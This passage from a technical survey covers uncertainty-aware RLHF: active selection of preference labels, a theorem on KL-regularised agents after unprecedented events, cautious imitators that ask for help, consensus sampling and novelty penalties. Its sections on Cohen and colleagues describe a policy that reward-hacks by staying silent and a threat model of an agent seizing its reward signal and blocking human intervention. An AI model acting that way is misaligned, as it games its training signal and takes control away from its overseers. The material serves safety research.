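Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, so drawing z at random and scoring many responses with it is like drawing one reward function from a posterior. In the experiment, z was a number from 1 to 10 that selected one of ten small networks, or heads. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units, and all ten received the same features from the last layer of Gemini Nano, a small language model whose weights stayed frozen.

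The system was therefore an ensemble whose heads shared a body. The training loss included a penalty for moving each head's weights away from their own random starting values. These starting values act as the prior, as in an ordinary ensemble, and the penalty preserves the heads' disagreement where comparisons are scarce.

Double Thompson sampling then chooses a pair to label:

1. The language model writes 100 responses to a prompt.
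2. The algorithm draws a head at random and takes the response that this head scores highest.
3. It draws a head again and takes that head's favourite.
4. If both favourites are the same response, it repeats the second draw up to 30 times, and after that takes a random response.
5. A rater compares the two responses, and the label joins the training data for all the heads.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with infomax, which picks the pair for which the predicted chance that one response beats the other varies most across the heads. Suppose response A scores 2.5 under six heads and 1.5 under the other four, while response B scores 2 under all ten. Response C scores −1 under five heads and −5 under the other five, and response D scores −3 under all ten. The predicted chance that A beats B has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the heads, and the predicted chance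 that C beats D has one of 0.38. Infomax therefore selects C and D, although every head scores both far below A and B. Double Thompson sampling almost always selects A and B, because every head gives its highest score to one of them.

Two simpler baselines did not use uncertainty estimates. Passive exploration picked two responses at random for comparison. Boltzmann exploration used a reward model that gave each response a single score, and picked responses with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature). It worked best at low temperatures, where it mostly picked the responses with the highest scores.

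Dwaracherla and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model, which they built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. They sampled each label from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probability. They labelled 32 pairs at a time and updated the learned reward model after each batch. To evaluate the learned model, they used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then used the gold model to compare that pick with a single response from Gemini Nano.

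Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information that didn't help identify the best responses. Double Thompson sampling also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the strongest method without uncertainty estimates. Part of its advantage over passive exploration probably comes from comparing good responses with each other, which Boltzmann exploration also does, but the uncertainty estimates helped as well.

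They also tested whether the heads' disagreement was meaningful. The epistemic network predicted single labels about as well as the ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting several labels jointly. Suppose that, for two nearly identical comparisons, half of the ten heads give the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%. A single model that predicts 50% for each comparison assigns a 25% probability to both labels favoring the first response. The ten heads together assign this a probability of 41%, and after one label favors the first response, they give an 82% probability that the next will too. Joint predictions therefore show whether a label would reduce the uncertainty behind a 50% prediction.

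### Labelling fresh samples from the current policy

A developer can also gather useful labels without a posterior. The current policy generates two responses, a person compares them, and the developer updates the reward model and the policy, then repeats the process. Each round of labels therefore covers the kinds of responses the policy currently produces. If the policy starts to exploit the reward model, the overrated responses appear among the samples, and raters can mark them down.

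Labeling random pairs works well for common faults. If 10% of the policy's responses contain an empty loop like the one about compliance and integrity, 18% of random pairs will include exactly one response with a loop. If only one response in 10,000 contains a loop, 20,000 random pairs will include only about four such comparisons. A system that drew 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts would find about 32 loops and could ask people to label a comparison for each.

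The selection rule determines whether the rater is asked about the loop. If every head confidently overrates the loop, the heads' predictions of the winner hardly vary, so infomax doesn't choose it. Double Thompson sampling would choose it because every head gives it the highest score. Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would also choose it, without using uncertainty estimates. Asking about the highest-scoring responses can therefore expose an error shared by the whole ensemble, as long as the rater recognizes it.

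Some of the same researchers scaled up the approach two years later. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. Their gold reward model came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. They compared four methods:

| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Pair that receives a label |
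|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | A policy updated after every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | A policy updated after every 64 labels | Pair with the highest variance among 16 responses |

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Online RLHF, which collects labels on fresh responses but doesn't use uncertainty to choose among them, also did much better than offline RLHF. The tenfold saving therefore comes partly from fresh responses and partly from choosing among them. Asghari and colleagues plot both online methods, and the uncertainty-guided one does better, but they don't state how many labels it saves over online RLHF.

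They also project that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion labels in offline RLHF. Nobody has tested this projection. It comes from extending a curve with two fitted parameters, and a billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts they had.

Fresh labelling can make training unstable, and earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to both signals, which they call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate. Developers who adopt fresh labelling may therefore have to stabilise training before the quality of their uncertainty estimates matters.

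The new system had 100 heads. Each added the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one, so that the heads would still differ where data were scarce. Together they increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. The selection rule was essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Infomax may have wasted fewer labels here because the policy was improving, so there were fewer poor responses to ask people about.

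One of their examples shows the kind of pair the variance rule selects. The task was to classify the sentiment of a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the one with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair could teach the reward model little more than a preference for brevity.

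Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, directly compared choosing pairs by uncertainty with drawing fresh pairs at random. They used a 70-million-parameter policy and a reward model of the same design, and estimated uncertainty with a Laplace approximation over the roughly 512 weights of the reward model's last layer. An existing reward model, PairRM, acted as the rater.

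One method picks the first response by Thompson sampling. It picks the second by a weighted sum of two standardized scores, one for how strong the second response looks and one for how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is. The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only the uncertainty score, to 1, which uses only the strength score.

| Labels | Random fresh pairs (%) | Best α (%) | Average over five values of α (%) |
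|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (three runs) | 56.1 | 59.7 (α = 0.5) | 59.0 |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9 | 63.5 (α = 1) | 60.8 |

The figures are the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Reporting the best of five settings tends to overstate the gain, so the average across settings is a fairer estimate. It was 2.9 percentage points with 1,400 labels and 5.9 with 3,500. Every setting beat the baseline, but the baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that single runs at this scale are unreliable. Cercola and colleagues did not test whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies.

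### Why the results differ

Gleave and Irving's method chose from 16 existing comparisons each time, while Dwaracherla and colleagues' method could choose from the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 responses to each prompt. With more pairs to choose from, a method with good uncertainty estimates has more chances to find a useful comparison.

The two studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving tested accuracy on ordinary comparisons, and a random sample of these is good training data for that test. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 responses. Most random pairs contain two mediocre responses, so choosing pairs at random is a weaker baseline in that test.

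Methods that choose from a fixed pool can still succeed. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributes earlier poor results to redundant choices. A system that ranks comparisons by uncertainty alone may fill a batch with near-copies of the same question. In the earlier example, where half of the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, one label gives 0.53 bits of information. Labeling a near-identical pair as well adds only 0.21 bits, while labeling an unrelated pair with the same disagreement would add the full 0.53.

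Their method therefore also favors prompts that spread the selected data more widely across the language model's feature space. On two datasets of human preferences, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random choice. Redundancy probably explains only part of Gleave and Irving's result, because they drew 16 new candidates at random for each choice, which already makes near-copies less likely.

A shared pretrained model can't be the whole explanation either, because the ten heads in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment all used identical frozen features and so had more in common than Gleave and Irving's ensemble members. Holding each head near its own starting weights may have preserved useful disagreement that ordinary fine-tuning loses. Choosing among a hundred ordinary responses is also easier with these features than recognizing a response unlike anything in the data.

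Noisy labels make every method of choosing comparisons less effective. If half of the members predict 60% and half predict 40%, a label gives only 0.03 bits, about one-eighteenth of the information it gives when they predict 90% and 10%. But the simulated labels were noisy too. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a split of roughly 75 to 25. So the successful and unsuccessful experiments did not clearly differ in how noisy their labels were.

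The noise in the gold model's labels differs in kind from the noise in human labels. The gold model gives each response a fixed score and draws labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as the learned reward model assumes. Human raters may want different things, or use shortcuts such as rewarding copied sentences. The gold model also judged the final responses, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so the evaluation could not reveal the gold model's own systematic errors.

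Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried the same methods with both kinds of rater. They also introduced PreferenceEKF, which keeps a posterior over a small set of directions in the network's weights. Their 12 tasks involved simulated robots and mazes, and each label compared two short recordings of movement. After eight initial labels, each method chose 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000.

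The method first trains the network on the eight labelled pairs and saves its weights at 200 points during training. The main directions in which the weights moved define a matrix A, and the method considers only weights of the form

θ = Az + θ\*

where θ\* is the final set of trained weights and z is a list of 200 numbers. The posterior is a Gaussian over z. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, approximates the Bradley-Terry probability by a linear function and updates the posterior:

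new mean = old mean + K · (label − predicted probability)

The gain K is large in directions that are still uncertain and strongly affect the prediction, and the update narrows the posterior in those directions. The filter doesn't need to reprocess old labels. A full run took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 minutes for a Laplace approximation that Zhou and Biyik recomputed after every label.

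To choose a query, PreferenceEKF draws 100 values of z and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. With simulated labels, this hardly helped. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each method predicted held-out labels, using a normalized average of the log-likelihood over the whole run. Choosing queries actively raised this measure by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks and by 0.04 for the Laplace approximation, but by only 0.01 for PreferenceEKF, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

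With active choice, PreferenceEKF still beat the ensemble by 0.05, so it would have stayed about 0.04 ahead even with randomly chosen comparisons. In these tasks, learning better from each label helped at least as much as choosing better comparisons to label. The policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well, whichever method produced the reward model.

When crowdworkers provided the labels, choosing comparisons actively did not beat choosing them at random for any of the five methods, and all five predicted the labels poorly. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the raters. A posterior centred on one reward function cannot represent two groups of people who want different things.

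| Study | Responses | Rater | Baseline | Result of uncertainty-guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed pool | People | Random pairs | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | People | Random pairs | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
| Zhou and Biyik | Fixed pool | Simulated | Random pairs | Clear gain for the ensemble, not for PreferenceEKF |
| Zhou and Biyik | Fixed pool | People | Random pairs | No gain |
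| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fresh, from an unchanging model | Simulated | Random fresh pairs | About 90% fewer labels |
| Cercola and colleagues | Fresh, from the current policy | Simulated | Random fresh pairs | Average gain of 2.9 to 5.9 points in accuracy |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh, from the current policy | Simulated | Offline RLHF | Over 90% fewer labels, partly from fresh responses |

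None of these studies used human raters to compare uncertainty-guided choice with fresh labelling, the comparison that matters most to a developer. The simulated results suggest that uncertainty-guided choice could reduce the amount of labelling needed, but the size of the reduction with human labels is unknown. Fresh labelling is the safer first step, and error bars are worth adding if raters' time is the main constraint and the raters broadly agree on what they want.

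### Trying a response without using it

In the language experiments, trying a response means writing it and giving it to a rater. When the policy wrote responses for comparison, Asghari and colleagues had it draw each token from the five most likely, which made the responses more varied. For evaluation, it always took the most likely token. A system can therefore try varied responses during labelling and behave more predictably in use.

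Optimism is acceptable when choosing comparisons to label because a rater can mark down harmful advice before anyone follows it. It does take up the rater's time and sometimes exposes them to disturbing text. Inaccurate error bars also do less damage here than under pessimism, because a badly chosen pair wastes one label, while a penalty that misses an overrated response may let training reinforce it thousands of times.

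Experimental answers are riskier when the labels come from users. Dwaracherla and colleagues point to chatbot conversations as a growing source of labels, but a user who asks about a drug dose may act on an experimental answer before rating it. In the earlier example of the familiar and the new action, one free trial was worth about 24 successes over 1,000 later uses and had a 25% chance of failure. Since one trial in four fails, a trial whose consequences fall on a user is worthwhile only if a failure does less harm than losing about 96 successes. A trial that risks an odd joke would probably meet this condition, but one that risks a wrong dose would not.

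An agent's action takes effect when the agent tries it, so a low rating may come too late. A rater can reject a draft email before the agent sends it, but can't restore the only copy of a file after the agent deletes it. Before taking an action that no one can undo, the agent has to ask the rater, who then judges a description of the action instead of its result. Asghari and colleagues leave agents whose actions have delayed consequences to future work.

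## Uncertainty in the policy: staying close to a Bayesian imitator

So far the posterior has covered what people prefer, but it can instead cover what a trusted person would do. The KL penalty already relies on such a prediction, because the reference policy predicts what people would write and may differ from what they actually would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference matters most in new situations, where the prediction is uncertain.

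In this approach, the reference policy is a Bayesian imitator. It has a posterior over hypotheses about the trusted person, and each hypothesis assigns a probability to every action the person might take. To predict the next action, the imitator averages these probabilities, weighted by the posterior.

Suppose an agent learns from an office worker who looks after a shared drive, and one day the drive is full for the first time. Under the archiving hypothesis, the worker now moves old files to an archive. Under the deleting hypothesis, she behaves identically in every situation seen so far but deletes old files when the drive is full. The demonstrations include no full drive, so they can't separate the two, and the prior leaves them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator gives deletion a probability of

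0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

A policy that always deletes has a KL divergence from the imitator of ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of KL when it uses natural logarithms). If the worker would never delete files, the policy's divergence from her is infinite. Limiting the divergence from the imitator to 1 nat for this decision would let a policy delete 69% of the time, and even a tight limit of 0.1 nats would let it delete 26% of the time.

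The penalty is weaker still when the agent repeats an action. The imitator predicts each action from the whole history, including the agent's own actions. After one deletion, only the deleting hypothesis fits the history, so the imitator predicts further deletions with certainty and they add no penalty. A hundred deletions therefore incur the same total penalty as one, 2.3 nats. If β = 1 and the reward model scores each deletion 0.1 higher than archiving, one deletion raises the reward by less than its penalty, but a hundred raise it by 10 for the same penalty.

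This can happen even with good imitation training, which makes the person's KL divergence from the imitator small. Here that divergence is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.1 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each have a small divergence from the imitator but an infinite divergence from each other.

### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could predict the person's actions. A program n bits long has a prior weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The complexity K of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

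The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and now occurs. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximizes, such as the sum of its future rewards. For any target value v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, there is a policy that exceeds v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, measured in bits over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

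Here ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The last term is the hardest to interpret. The search needs the product v · ξ(h) to determine when to stop, but a slight adjustment to v can make the product a simple number.

The proof builds a twin for every program p that might describe the person. The twin copies p until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. These instructions add at most Δ bits, so the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of p. Because E has never happened, p and its twin have made identical predictions, so the demonstrations have not changed the ratio of their weights. Together, the twins therefore have at least 2^−Δ of the posterior, and the imitator assigns at least that share of its probability to the high-reward policy. If Δ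 is 20 bits, the share is about one in a million and the divergence is at most 13.9 nats. In the example, the deleting hypothesis is a twin of the archiving hypothesis, and E is the drive becoming full.

The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations. More experience helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. The description grows slowly, because reaching a new time step is itself an unprecedented event. Specifying the millionth step takes roughly 20 bits and the billionth roughly 30, so a thousandfold increase in experience adds about 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But that event might occur long after any real system has stopped running, so the logarithmic estimate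 is more relevant in practice. An agent can imitate the reference policy and save its KL budget until a suitable event occurs.

To conclude that such an agent is dangerous, one must also assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful and that the agent can find them. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and stops people from intervening. The theorem shows only that a KL limit above Δ would not exclude such a policy, however reliably the trusted person avoids it.

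They do not blame the choice of KL divergence, because total variation distance, another common measure, does worse. It compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same outcomes, without taking ratios. With a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility, even if the reference policy copies the person perfectly. A KL limit at least keeps an action impossible if the reference policy gives it a probability of zero.

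### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. The policy wrote the teacher's side of a conversation with a student. After each student reply, it received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's reference policy. Cohen and colleagues trained only a single layer of weights, which took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its next-token probabilities.

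They first tried the usual KL penalty but could not find a workable coefficient. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and raising the coefficient enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation and trained it with PPO for 6 million steps. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

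The policies learned to say nothing. When the student was silent too, the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5, and the short turns left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added little. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not make this switch and only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

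GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the one from the less optimized teacher. The table shows how often it did so, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Less optimized teacher, against more optimized | Judged better (%) | Judged more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, against 10 nats | 84.7 ± 4.1 | 71.0 ± 5.1 |
| Mixtral, against 20 nats | 88.7 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.2 |
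| 10 nats, against 20 nats | 82.3 ± 4.3 | 85.7 ± 4.0 |

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should monitor total KL divergence, because a single switch to a different kind of behaviour can add little divergence and leave the average per token low.

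A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy is further from the people in the training data than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess, because they did not measure the data. Mixtral predicts documents of all kinds, including broken transcripts, and it may be correct that a run of empty turns usually continues. In that case the mistake is to trust the documents Mixtral learned to predict, and a better-informed imitator would make the same prediction.

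The experiment also did not vary the quantities that matter in the theorem, which are how much the reference model had learned and how new the situation was. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, whereas a high-reward policy in the theorem is simple because a short program can search for it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can find a simple, poor behaviour that adds little KL divergence from the reference model, and make it permanent.

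### Requiring agreement between hypotheses

The proposed remedy replaces the average with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives to an action. It uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). In the example of the shared drive, the archiving hypothesis gives deletion a probability of zero, so the minimum is also zero and always deleting has an infinite KL penalty. The deleting hypothesis also gives archiving a probability of zero. Since no action has a positive probability under both hypotheses, the imitator asks the worker instead of acting by itself.

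Usually the hypotheses agree in part. Suppose the worker might also leave the files where they are, and the two hypotheses describe a cautious and a less cautious worker:

| | Archive | Leave | Delete | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious worker (weight 0.9) | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Less cautious worker (weight 0.1) | 50% | 20% | 30% | |
| Average | 77% | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| Minimum | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

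The minimum probabilities add up to only 70%, so the imitator asks the person to choose the action the remaining 30% of the time. The person's choice updates the posterior. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence in the 2021 design, so it can't make deletion look normal by deleting files.

A parameter α determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The imitator ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01, both hypotheses in the table qualify at first. If the worker answers six questions by archiving, the weight of the less cautious hypothesis falls to 0.7%, so the imitator drops it and stops asking about full drives.

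A larger α means fewer questions but risks dropping the true hypothesis. If the cautious hypothesis had been the one with a weight of 0.1, an imitator with α = 0.2 would have ignored it and deleted files 30% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, that hypothesis stays in the plausible set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the minimum probability the set gives an action can't exceed the probability that the real person would take it. A policy then diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as it does from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person.

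Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". A reward maximizer that follows the new rule must be able to decline to act, because sometimes no action stays within its KL limit. Ideally, it would then ask a person.

The guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses describe the person correctly, an assumption that Demski questions for Bayesian methods in general. It also covers only harm that the person would avoid, so if the person would delete the files, the deletion passes every check.

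### How many questions it takes

The imitator's probability of asking falls over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if one cubes this probability at each step and adds up the results over an infinite run, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For two actions, w of one in a million and α = 10^−8, the limit is about 5 × 10^31. It proves that questions eventually become rare but says nothing useful about when.

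In a toy example by the same researchers, an imitator needed far fewer questions. It learned to send restaurant requests for three clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 hypotheses about how the human agent chose them and α = 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client became dissatisfied enough to leave. A client needed a recommendation in only three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked in about 4% of those steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across plausible hypotheses, and the imitator used the lowest value. The researchers included the true hypothesis on the list, and all the hypotheses had the same simple form, so the example does not show how often a system imitating a real person would ask questions.

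In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post on the 2021 result, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the number of queries. Suppose many harmful hypotheses each predict the person perfectly except at one critical moment, which differs between hypotheses. One answer then eliminates only the hypotheses that fail at that moment, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses. If the correct hypothesis took 100 bits more to describe than the simplest harmful one, there could be about 2^100 harmful hypotheses with at least as much weight as the correct one. Christiano did not find a gap of 100 bits surprising for models that take a trillion bits to describe.

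Cohen accepted the worst case but considered it unrealistic. In his view, a harmful hypothesis needs code to predict the person and more code to decide when to deviate, so the honest one should be shorter. He also noted that a single question is enough to interrupt any one harmful hypothesis, whatever its weight. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since the shortest description of something can be a program that generates another program. They disagree about which hypotheses would be simple for a learning system, and the theorem does not settle this.

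Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the person's behaviour is deterministic. It assumes a known upper limit ε on the total prior weight of harmful hypotheses and a known lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true one. To choose between two actions, the system compares the total weight of the hypotheses that favour each. It asks the person unless one action leads by more than ε, because harmful hypotheses could not have produced such a lead. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions in the deterministic case. He still doubted that ε/δ is small enough for the system to run that many hypotheses for each prediction, as it might have to, and said that many such systems might all stop and wait at the same time.

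### From the ideal imitator to real models

Pretrained language models resemble the ideal imitator in that pretraining minimizes the KL divergence of the data from the model, which is also the right objective for a Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

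The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Training produces one network, which Christiano compares to finding the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. A single network can still express uncertainty through its output probabilities, but nothing guarantees that it gives a reward-maximizing twin the same probability that Solomonoff induction would. Training also can't reinforce a behaviour until the policy has sampled it. The policy can learn silence one message at a time, with a reward at each step, but it might never sample a complicated plan that starts after a rare event.

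The experiment with Mixtral makes the theory plausible for simple behaviours but is weak evidence about complicated ones. In a forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suggests that the KL term mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly constrains long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. The KL penalty for switching behaviour applies only once, which would explain such a pattern. When developers set β to zero, as Yin and colleagues did, the KL term drops out of the objective entirely.

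The theorem does not imply that imitation by itself is dangerous. An imitator that gives a terrible action a probability of one in a million takes it about once in a million attempts, while a reward maximizer can seek it out and take it every time. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and argues that each fails.

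In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the remedy would hold back useful systems. One pointed out that it stops working when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can often judge a result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance, but still expect it to allow a "decently superhuman" system. A KL budget of 10 nats lets the policy pick an action that the person would take only once in 22,000 attempts, so the policy could consistently perform as well as the person does on very rare occasions. But it could not use a method that some plausible hypothesis rules out for this person.

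Nobody can run the proposed imitator exactly, because it would have to weigh every possible program. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still presents it as a theoretical alternative. An obvious approximation is to train several imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. Imitators built on one pretrained model could share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did, and silence might be a plausible reply under all of them.

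Language models also never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so using the minimum penalizes an action without ruling it out. If one imitator gives an action a probability of 1% and another gives it one in a billion, a policy that always takes the action has a KL penalty of 5.3 nats against their average and 20.7 nats against their minimum. Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy could always take the action if the penalty used the average, but not if it used the minimum.

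Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that works with existing models. It requires k models and an assumption that at least s of them are safe, without saying which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

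If consensus sampling rejects the response, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains. The chance of an unsafe response is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. Suppose one of three models gives a harmful response a probability of 30% and the other two give it 0.01% each. Picking a model at random would produce the response about 10% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 10, consensus sampling produces it at most 0.1% of the time.

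This method counts models equally and has no posterior, so it can't learn which to trust. Its main difficulty is that even harmless language models may overlap very little, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, ten attempts all fail in 90% of cases. A hundred attempts would reduce this to 37% but raise the limit on risk tenfold. The cautious imitator has the same difficulty with long responses. If its hypotheses left a 1% probability of asking at each token, it would ask at least once in 87% of 200-token responses. Kalai and colleagues tested their method on synthetic distributions and image generation, and left ways of increasing the overlap mostly to future work.

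An agent can also decide when to ask for help by measuring how familiar its situation is. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise asks again. It never observes a reward, and its goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor over the whole run. This is demanding because small risks accumulate. An added risk of 0.1% per step becomes a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps, so the total added risk has to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

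## Penalising unfamiliar responses without a posterior

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations needs a measure of familiarity, but not a posterior. A chat system could use such a measure to avoid unfamiliar responses. A novelty detector measures how much a response differs from the detector's training examples, and it needs no human ratings. Yu and colleagues built one for best-of-n sampling. Whether a novelty detector can replace error bars depends on how often unfamiliar responses also have uncertain rewards.

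### From curiosity to caution

The detector adapts random network distillation (2018). A target network with fixed random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on inputs the system has already seen. The predictor is usually accurate on similar inputs and inaccurate on others, so its error measures novelty. Exploring systems add this error to their reward as a form of curiosity, whereas Yu and colleagues subtract it, which they call caution.

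They also replace the random target with part of the reward model:

1. The policy writes responses to a set of training prompts. Nobody rates them.
2. The first ten layers of the frozen reward model turn each response into features T(x, y).
3. A lighter network P learns to predict those features from the text, by minimizing the squared error.
4. For a new prompt, the policy writes n responses, and each gets a novelty score u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
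5. The system picks the response with the highest r(x, y) − k · u(x, y), after rescaling rewards and novelty scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This is the pessimistic rule with a novelty score in place of the standard deviation.

### What happened as n grew

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 problems and on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. They raised n from 1 to 512 and counted how often the selected response had the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

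| Selection by | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BigBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Novelty detector | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the overoptimization and scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the reward model alone at n = 512. The paper's figure of 15.5% is a relative gain and appears to compare the combination's best result with the reward model's at n = 512. A developer who had chosen the best n for the reward model would have gained 3.3 points from adding the detector.

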